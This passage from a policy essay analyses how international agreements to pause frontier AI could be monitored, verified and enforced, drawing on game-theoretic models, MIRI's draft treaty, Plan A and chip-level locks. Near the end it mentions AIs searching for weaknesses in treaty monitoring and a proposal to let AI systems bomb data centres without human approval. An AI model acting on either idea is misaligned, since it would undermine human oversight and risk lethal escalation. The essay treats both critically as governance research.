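The length of the delay depends partly on how the agreement works. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements that only verify how countries use their chips with agreements that build the restrictions into the chips. Nobody can abandon built-in restrictions overnight, which seems to make them safer, but if one country has secretly learned to disable them, the other may need a long time to unlock its own chips after it finds out. With verification alone, the injured country can respond immediately. On Gan's figures, a two-month delay in unlocking chips would cut the life of the agreement from 18.9 months to 10.9.

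Safety research could also help. Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader, then considers an agreement that requires the follower to keep up. In the simulations with a 36-month pause, this requirement lowers the chance of catastrophe from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent, or by about a third. Applying the same proportional cut to the 10 per cent risk in the game raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6 and makes the agreement last until month 25.5 instead of 18.9.

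That extension is probably overstated. The cut is 0.7 percentage points in the simulation but 3.2 points in the game. Each point adds about two months, so a 0.7-point cut would extend the agreement by only about a month and a half. Gan presents the longer figure as an illustration, not an estimate.

### Rivals closer in strength

The follower in the main example depends heavily on copying. Its own research is as slow as if it had 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. A stronger follower could catch up much faster, and if it does no copying, its catch-up time has an exact formula:

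T = 12 × log₂(1 + (1 − 2^(−L/12)) × 2^(−d/12) ÷ k)

Here L is the follower's lag in months, d is how far into the pause it starts cheating, and k is its research capacity relative to the leader's. With equal compute, k is 1, and a six-month lag gives 12 × log₂(1.293), or 4.4 months, at the start of the pause. Deterring this follower takes 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, more than the two countries will pay for even on the first day. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could start, but by this formula it would last only about five months.

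For the United States and China, the result depends on the size of the American lead. The forecasts for Plan A discussed earlier gave China a tenth of the American compute before the deal, which makes k the square root of 0.1, or 0.32. With the seven-month lag that Finke assumes, China's catch-up time would be about 12 months and an agreement could last about 13. With a three-month lag, closer to the one Raschka measured for the best Chinese open-weight model, the catch-up time would be seven months and the agreement would last about two weeks. Copying would shorten these times. Governments would have to agree on the size of the lead much more precisely than analysts do now.

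If the two countries are equally capable, any secret progress puts the violator ahead at once, and the window as defined so far disappears. Gan then asks how large a lead would be decisive. An agreement can last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months at full speed, but no agreement is possible if six months is enough. Nobody has measured how large a lead would be decisive for AI, and the answer may depend on how the leading country uses it.

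### Whether the other country would restart

Deterrence works only if a country that discovers a violation would restart its programme. In the main example it would, because racing has a payoff of 1.0 and waiting has a payoff of 0.6. But racing also raises the risk of catastrophe, and the 40 per cent risk in the game is much lower than the risk in Gan's own simulations.

In the simulations, a race that starts at the beginning of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. With the other values unchanged, racing is then worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2. Waiting is worth at least 0.2 × 1 − 0.2 = 0, even if one country's programme is as dangerous as two. A leader that caught the follower cheating would therefore prefer to keep waiting. The follower would know this, so monitoring could not deter it.

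After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough for the threat to be believable. The agreement then holds until month 10.4. It probably ends so early because the same research makes cheating and racing less frightening, so the countries have less reason to pay for monitoring. On these figures, deterrence supports the pause for only about four months, and the countries would have to get through the first six without it.

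A lower risk of catastrophe does not necessarily help the agreement last. The 80 per cent figure comes from a scenario in which one country developing AI at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If that chance is 25 per cent, a race carries a 28 per cent risk and the threat to restart is believable from the first day. But avoiding the race is then worth so little that the agreement lasts only 0.1 months, or 5.3 months if the monitoring cost is halved.

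The 75 per cent figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers it "for the sake of example".

Part of the problem is that Gan's model allows only one response to a violation, which is to join a dangerous race. A country unwilling to do that might still impose sanctions or attack the violator's data centres. Either could make the threat more believable, though an attack has its own dangers.

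### Which results survive other assumptions

Gan also assumes that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower overtakes it. The calibrated model doesn't support this if the goal is to reach the top of the capability scale first. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower passes the frozen frontier, but then it has nobody to copy, and its own research is about an eighth as fast as the leader's. The leader restarts and still reaches the top first, in month 39.6. The follower's breakout is decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower can use it for a cyberattack.

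The payoffs matter just as much, and Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. If an unanswered breakout were worth 4 instead of 3.2, ξ would be ln(3/1.5), or 0.69. Inspectors would have to catch half of all violations in time, the critical window would be 12.5 months, and the agreement could not start.

False alarms could have the same effect. Gan assumes that every finding is true, but Avenhaus shows that false accusations make deterrence harder, because a country gains less by complying if it may be punished anyway. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a false alarm starts a race between two honest countries. Compliance is then worth 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 2.2. Inspectors would have to catch 45 per cent of violations instead of 32, and the countries would gain only 1.2 from the agreement instead of 1.5. The critical window would rise to 13.6 months,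 again too long for the agreement to start. Making evidence more reliable may therefore help more than collecting it more often.

Lowering the monitoring cost can move the result a long way in the other direction. Coe and Vaynman treat the inspection budget as negligible beside the cost of an arms race, whereas in Gan's example monitoring uses up more than half of the gain from cooperation on the first day. If monitoring cost a tenth as much, the critical window would be three weeks. By the equation for the gap, the follower's catch-up time would not fall to three weeks until about month 69, after the five-year pause in Plan A would have ended.

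The security risk of revealing information might then become the main limit on monitoring. The monitoring needed for deterrence doubles within two years, and at some point a country may refuse to reveal any more, however cheap the inspections are. Gan does not account for this risk.

Coe and Vaynman also prove a result that is a serious objection to the claim that fast breakout makes inspections pointless. If monitoring did not make the monitored country less secure, two countries could always make a deal, even if one could arm very quickly and the other could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, arming in violation of a deal would play out just as it would have without the deal, so signing would leave neither side militarily worse off. But the result assumes that the deal doesn't slow the response, and a country that has shut down its AI research for two years may need months to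 restart it.

Some of Gan's other inputs move the date a great deal, and others hardly at all:

| Change to the main example | Last month the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months, not 18 | 19.1 |
| Compute doubles every three months, not six | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55 per cent of control in a race, not 50 | 10.8 |
| The leader would get 45 per cent | 25.7 |
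| The leader's own breakout time also shrinks, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

A small shift in the odds of winning a race matters because the country that expects to gain less from sharing control has less to lose by cheating. Here, that country can also catch up faster as the pause goes on.

The date of 18.9 months is therefore not a forecast, but other results hold much more widely. As long as the four outcomes keep the same order of preference, imperfect detection can deter a breakout, and halving the window doubles the monitoring needed. Gan also finds that the window is shorter after two years in every comparison between closer rivals that starts with one.

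That last result depends on growing compute. If the follower's chips and methods stayed fixed from the start of the pause until it caught up, the second term in the equation would no longer grow with time, and the catch-up time would be about 15 months no matter when the follower cheated. A government that wants a long agreement can either pay for more and more monitoring or limit the growth that makes it necessary.

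## Designing an agreement around a target breakout time

A proposal published in September 2026 follows the Iran nuclear deal in basing its limits on how long a party would need to get from the permitted systems to a dangerous one. Most other proposals for limiting AI focus on whether the permitted systems are themselves safe. Under the 2026 proposal, even a harmless model could be too advanced to allow if a skilled, well-funded team could make it dangerous before anyone caught them.

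The proposal treats two abilities as dangerous: fully automating AI research, so that AI improves itself without human help, and helping someone use a biological weapon. It calls for a breakout time of at least two to three years.

Only one of those years is for responding, and the rest is a margin for error. The author wants a year to respond because institutions move slowly, but concedes that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. If the parties aim for three years and overestimate the breakout time by a factor of three, they still have one year. The same mistake with a one-year target would leave them four months.

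### Deleting models that already exist

The author guesses that, at the current pace, AI is one or two years from fully automating its own development. A two-year target would therefore probably rule out some existing models. The proposal would require deleting the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Governments would find this much harder to agree on than a freeze, because companies would lose products they already sell.

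Deletion might also provide less time than the target requires, because a breakout can always start from the best open-weight model, which nobody can delete. The author estimates that open models are six to eight months behind the leading closed ones. Adding that lag to the one or two years gives 18 to 32 months, so deletion alone would reach the two-year minimum only if the longer estimates are right. With the three-month lag that Raschka measured, the range is 15 to 27 months.

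Even these figures are generous for a company that built one of the deleted models. With 100,000 H100s, it could repeat a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. An agreement would have to limit the company to about 4,000 H100s to make the repeat take two years. Deletion does more to slow a party that has never trained such a model, because that party could no longer steal the model's weights or copy its answers.

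The agreement would have to gain the rest of the breakout time by allowing fewer chips. The proposal treats chips and models as partly interchangeable. A pause that allows GPT-6 and a certain number of chips might have the same breakout time as one that allows the weaker Fable 5.0 and twice as many chips.

It is uncertain how much a shortage of chips would slow research. Gan assumes that four times the compute doubles the speed of research, so doubling the breakout time would mean giving up 75 per cent of the chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, which implies a cut of about 63 per cent for the same doubling.

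### Can anyone measure two years?

Analysts of Iran's programme had a formula and the inspectors' counts, yet their estimates for nearly the same conditions ranged from seven months to a year. Estimates for AI vary far more. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites independent experts whose median dates for AI that automates AI research ran from 2028 to 2033, or between one and seven years from the end of 2026. Depending on which expert is right, today's best models are either several years from the danger or already too close to it for a two-year breakout target.

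In Gan's scenario, AI that automates machine learning engineering comes only 18 months before AI that surpasses human scientists. Staying two years away from AI that surpasses human scientists would therefore mean stopping before machine learning engineering is automated.

The most direct way to measure breakout time would be to give a team the permitted model and chips and see how long it takes to build the forbidden system, but a successful test would produce that system. Governments could stop the test partway and extrapolate, though they would overestimate the breakout time if progress sped up towards the end.

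A two-year breakout time therefore can't be a legal limit that inspectors check. Negotiators could still use it as a target for setting limits on things people can count, as they did with the one-year figure for Iran. For AI, those limits would apply to chips, operations and particular models.

The margin for error would also shrink as methods improve. If the length of the training run determines breakout time, a threefold margin would last about seven months if methods improve sixfold a year, or about 19 months if they improve twofold a year.

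### What each measure does for the timing

An agreement can change breakout time, detection time or response time:

| Measure | Effect on timing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer chips | Lengthens breakout time | Research slows by less than the cut in chips |
| A less capable permitted model | Lengthens breakout time | Anyone can still start from the best open-weight model |
| Limits on research | Keep breakout time from shrinking | Inspectors can miss ideas developed without chips |
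| Continuous monitoring | Shortens detection time | Does not widen the response window |
| A response prepared in advance | Shortens response time | Governments may not carry it out |
| Limits that tighten as methods improve | Restore lost breakout time | The parties have to agree on each change |

In the earlier example, a breakout took 29 days and the response took 14, which left a window of 15 days to detect the violation. Halving the chips would lengthen the breakout to 58 days and the window to 44. Halving the response time would lengthen the window only to 22 days. Continuous monitoring would leave the window at 15 days, but inspectors would almost never miss the violation. Since Harack and colleagues expect verification of data centres to take a few years to set up, a cut in chips would also have to cover the years before verification is in place.

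The proposal's author expects the limits to need changing and gives a toy example. Suppose the best permitted model, Model 8, is 20 per cent more powerful than Model 7, and somebody leaks a method that makes training 20 per cent more efficient. The authority in charge should then consider ordering parties to delete Model 8 and allowing nothing better than Model 7. If somebody instead releases an open-weight model above the limit, the authority should reduce the number of chips each party may hold.

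At a sixfold yearly gain, methods improve by 20 per cent about every five weeks, and even at a twofold gain they do so about every three months. No international body could order deletions that often, so the scheme depends on slowing research enough that leaks are rare. The author includes a ban on research into more efficient algorithms and expects it to stop most such work.

### MIRI's draft treaty

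MIRI's draft agreement would limit the number of operations in new training runs, track chips and ban some research. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would run the agreement. The last two columns of the table show how long a training run at the boundary of each band takes at 40 per cent utilisation.

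| Operations in a new training run | Rule | On 16 H100s | On 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed | Up to 18 days | Up to 4 minutes |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | 18 days to 5 years | 4 minutes to 7 hours |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | More than 5 years | More than 7 hours |

Together, the limits protect well against small hidden clusters, because the largest cluster that can legally go unmonitored would need five years to reach the banned range. They protect much less well against a government that expels the inspectors from a large site. The ceiling on training is low (the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as it allows), but it covers only new training. People could keep using existing models, so a breakout would start from the best model that exists when the treaty begins.

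MIRI acknowledges that a country with existing chips might be able to build superintelligence quickly, leaving others little time to stop it. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. MIRI's draft treaty keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and relies on strong verification and governments' willingness to enforce the rules. Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project. Diplomacy and sanctions seem too slow to stop a breakout that takes weeks, so in practice the treaty would depend on disrupting the project.

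The ban on research is there to stop the other limits from going out of date. MIRI gives three reasons for it:

- At the threefold annual gain that it assumes, the size of cluster that inspectors must monitor falls by two thirds each year, until ordinary consumer computers become dangerous.
- Progress can come in jumps. One estimate credits the transformer with a 7.2-fold saving, or almost two years of average progress at once.
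- An approach outside today's deep learning might need far less compute.

Governments would enforce the ban by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. MIRI thinks this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

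One critic thinks the 16-chip limit is much too low, because a cluster that small would need nearly 2,000 years to match the largest training runs to date. That is correct for today's methods. But if methods became three times as efficient each year, the same cluster could match those runs in one year after about seven years of progress, and MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades. A higher limit would be safe only if the ban on research worked very well.

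### Plan A's audited data centres

Plan A focuses more on watching AI closely than on keeping it far from danger. The two governments would put nearly all chips, old and new, into licensed data centres, where each side's auditors could check the other side's work. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to prepare. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview about the plan, puts the cost at less than $10 billion for the initial hardware, plus 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre.

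Companies would keep training and selling AI under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries would raise at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s the countries would stop raising the ceiling, with AI about as capable as the best human experts, and spend years using that AI for safety research.

Plan A does better against hidden projects than against open ones. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that a leading company had before the deal. A training run that took the company 29 days would take the project almost two and a half years, which is within the September proposal's target range. An open breakout would be much faster, because the permitted models would be close to the dangerous level and the stock of chips would keep growing. Plan A therefore needs extremely fast detection and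 response.

The plan is vague about how the two countries would decide what the ceiling allows. In its scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that learns on the job. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries.

A critical essay, *AI 2040*, argues that no government would put its economy at a rival's mercy without knowing how the two would settle disputes like this one. A Plan A author replied that they would welcome a better procedure, and that transparency backed by a threat is already better than no deal. Such a deal may be better than none, but that doesn't explain why the two governments would sign it.

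### Putting the rules inside the chips

Governments might also use the chips themselves to enforce the rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes AI chips with a second processor, in a tamper-resistant case, that checks what the main chip is doing. The second processor only provides evidence under a verification agreement, but under a rules agreement it also blocks forbidden work, such as training runs above a certain size when the model hasn't passed safety checks.

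Changing the rules would require signatures from every member of a small group of states or blocs. Each version of the rules might last three months, after which any chip without a newer version would lock itself. If the members couldn't agree on a new version, a majority could extend the old one. Plan A lacks this kind of procedure, but requiring unanimity makes the rules hard to tighten, because the member most willing to take risks can block any new restriction.

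Rules in the chips lengthen breakout time, since a government that wants to cheat must first defeat the hardware. The paper nevertheless leans towards verification, because the same locks slow down the other side's response. It sets out the choice facing a state as a simple inequality. Complying is better than cheating if

W × (1 − c) × p < 1

Let the agreement be worth 1, W be the value of winning an AI race, c be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and p be the chance that whoever cheats first wins. If W is 1.5 and c is 10 per cent, the agreement holds as long as p is below 74 per cent. If W is 2 and c is unchanged, p must stay below 56 per cent.

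p stays close to 50 per cent with near-live monitoring and no locks, but it could be much higher with locks that only the cheat has learned to get around.

Verification alone becomes unstable, however, if a short violation can be decisive, because the other side may lose before it can restart. In April 2025 the paper judged this unlikely, since near-live monitoring might leave a violator only hours to gain a decisive lead. That judgement could change under Plan A, whose growing stock of chips would make an intelligence explosion much faster. The case for building the rules into the chips themselves therefore gets stronger as an agreement lets the parties accumulate more of them.

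The locks would have to be very good. The paper suggests that inspectors test about one finished device in every thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one. With 10,000, enough for a sizeable training run, they would almost certainly find one. But a single compromised device may be enough to steal a model, and inspectors would have a 0.1 per cent chance of testing it. A software flaw could be worse, because it might unlock a huge number of chips at once.

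The same hardware could make the response faster. If each chip needs a regularly renewed licence from the rival government, the rival can stop a violation by refusing to renew. This works only if each licence lasts less time than a breakout takes. A government that cheated just after renewing a three-month licence could complete three 29-day training runs before its chips locked, whereas a daily licence would give it at most a day.

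### Threatening to destroy a violator's computers

One idea for a prepared response is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which its proponents model on nuclear deterrence. If a state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, by quietly spoiling a training run or even bombing the data centre. The proponents think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. States can make this threat without a treaty, but bombing a data centre inside a nuclear-armed country could start a war.

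Plan A is meant to make the attack less dangerous. The United States would build nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. Each side's chips would stop working without regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other. If one side broke the deal, the other would withhold the messages and destroy the violator's data centres, ideally without killing anyone. Each country could store about as much compute as it had before the deal somewhere the other side couldn't destroy it.

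In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations when they are sovereign countries with their own interests. Both would presumably want a great deal in return for hosting another country's military targets.

In Forethought's essay on Plan A, Davidson doubts that the threat would work even with the data centres in place, and he raises three objections.

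If detecting a violation takes several days, the intelligence explosion might already be over. Even if it were only half finished, the violator could copy out the new model and methods before it was bombed and use them to get ahead in the race to rebuild. It could also have millions of expert-level AIs look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson suggests that AI systems everywhere should have safeguards against doing this, but concedes that people strengthening the monitoring need to look for the same weaknesses.

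A reader of the essay at Forethought replied that good enough verification of compute would solve most of these problems. It would certainly help with detection. A commenter on Forethought's crosspost objected that a year of progress can't shrink to a day, because some experiments take a week however many chips there are. But an explosion lasting a few weeks would still leave very little time.

A violator could keep its computers from being destroyed in time by disabling the shutdown mechanism in advance and sending troops to defend its data centres. It would help if the agreement banned each country's forces from the area around its own data centres. The problem gets harder once a third power can build dangerous AI. If some of Europe's data centres were within reach of the United States and the rest within reach of China, the United States couldn't stop a European violation without China's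 help. China and Europe could also break the agreement together.

**Choosing to do it.** Davidson worries most that countries might not be willing to punish a violation. The fear of retaliation that makes nuclear deterrence work would here discourage a country from punishing a violator, because it would lose its own data centres in return. To stop the violator from quickly rebuilding, the attacks would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy. Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against controls on its exports, and the pressure against destroying whole industries would be far greater.

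China's threat to punish an American violation is especially weak because carrying it out would make China's own position far worse. China is expected to have more than half as much compute as the United States in 2040, but it would have only a tenth as much if both sides lost everything except their stored chips.

But the same figures make the American threat more believable, because destruction would turn an American lead of less than two to one into a lead of ten to one. The United States might even be tempted to falsely claim a violation. The *AI 2040* critique describes a similar danger from China, which might provoke the destruction to gain an advantage if its economy depended less on AI chips.

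Davidson's suggested fix is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without asking a human. This would cut the response time to almost nothing and remove the temptation to hesitate, but it would also remove the last chance to catch a false alarm. As the critique points out, radar can detect a missile launch, whereas the evidence of an AI breakout might be the opinion of experts who often disagree. An automatic attack seems reasonable only if the trigger is as clear as the expulsion of inspectors, and a careful violator would avoid doing anything so obvious.

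*Additional research for Plan A* suggests a version that would rely less on this threat by limiting mainly compute instead of algorithms. This version would reduce the stored capacity that worries Davidson and be easier to enforce. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one contributor to the plan thought heavy restrictions on chip supply could in many cases gain 15 to 30 years, even if research continued.

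That estimate assumes that no one discovers a much more efficient way to train AI. The reader who had more faith in verification worried about such a discovery, and thought software progress was harder to predict and govern than hardware progress. Limiting chips still looks like the better starting point, because a longer breakout time protects everyone even if governments become too afraid to act.

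### When the limits should end

MIRI's draft has no end date. MIRI suggests that governments might lift the limits once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI reliably pursue the goals that people intend) and agree on which methods work. Governments might also require strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to develop the next systems. MIRI thinks a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but could also be too short.

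Plan A seeks a shorter pause because it assumes that any deal will eventually break down. Alexander adds that a long delay also carries risks, since advanced AI might help prevent other disasters, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. In the scenario, the pause ends around 2040, when everyone is very certain that the AIs are fully aligned. Humans would still run ordinary government, but AIs would get the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, so that no leader could break the deal. Alexander thinks the AIs could then take until 2100, if necessary, to develop superintelligence. MIRI doubts that anyone will soon be certain enough about AI to end a pause this way.

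A fixed end date would have one advantage, since in Gan's model cheating stops being worthwhile near the end of a scheduled pause. But if all the limits ended on the same day, each party would prepare by stockpiling chips and methods, and the race would resume faster than before. Conditions like MIRI's don't set a date, but the parties could disagree about whether they had met the conditions. A party that expected to win the race would have a reason to say they had.

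Lifting the limits in steps would probably be safer, and a target breakout time gives a rule for doing so. The parties could allow a more capable model once they had shown that they could detect and stop violations faster, because they would then need less time. They could also allow one if better defences had made the forbidden capability less dangerous. If countries could detect a new virus and make a vaccine within weeks, for example, a model that helped someone design the virus would do less harm. The danger would then begin at a higher level of capability, further from what the agreement permits.

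The paper on hardware guarantees discusses a ratchet, under which the rules inside the chips could only become more permissive. Governments would start with very strict rules and approve more kinds of work as they learned which were safe. Chip owners might accept this more readily, since nobody could later impose stricter rules on them. But if better methods made a permitted kind of training dangerous, nobody could forbid it again.

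A stricter default would deal with this better. The paper describes chips that fall back on stricter basic rules when the current ones expire. If renewal required every member's signature, a disagreement would tighten the limits instead of leaving them to go out of date. But any one member could refuse to sign until the others gave it something it wanted. The stricter rules would therefore have to leave enough ordinary computing running that the others could tolerate them rather than give in.
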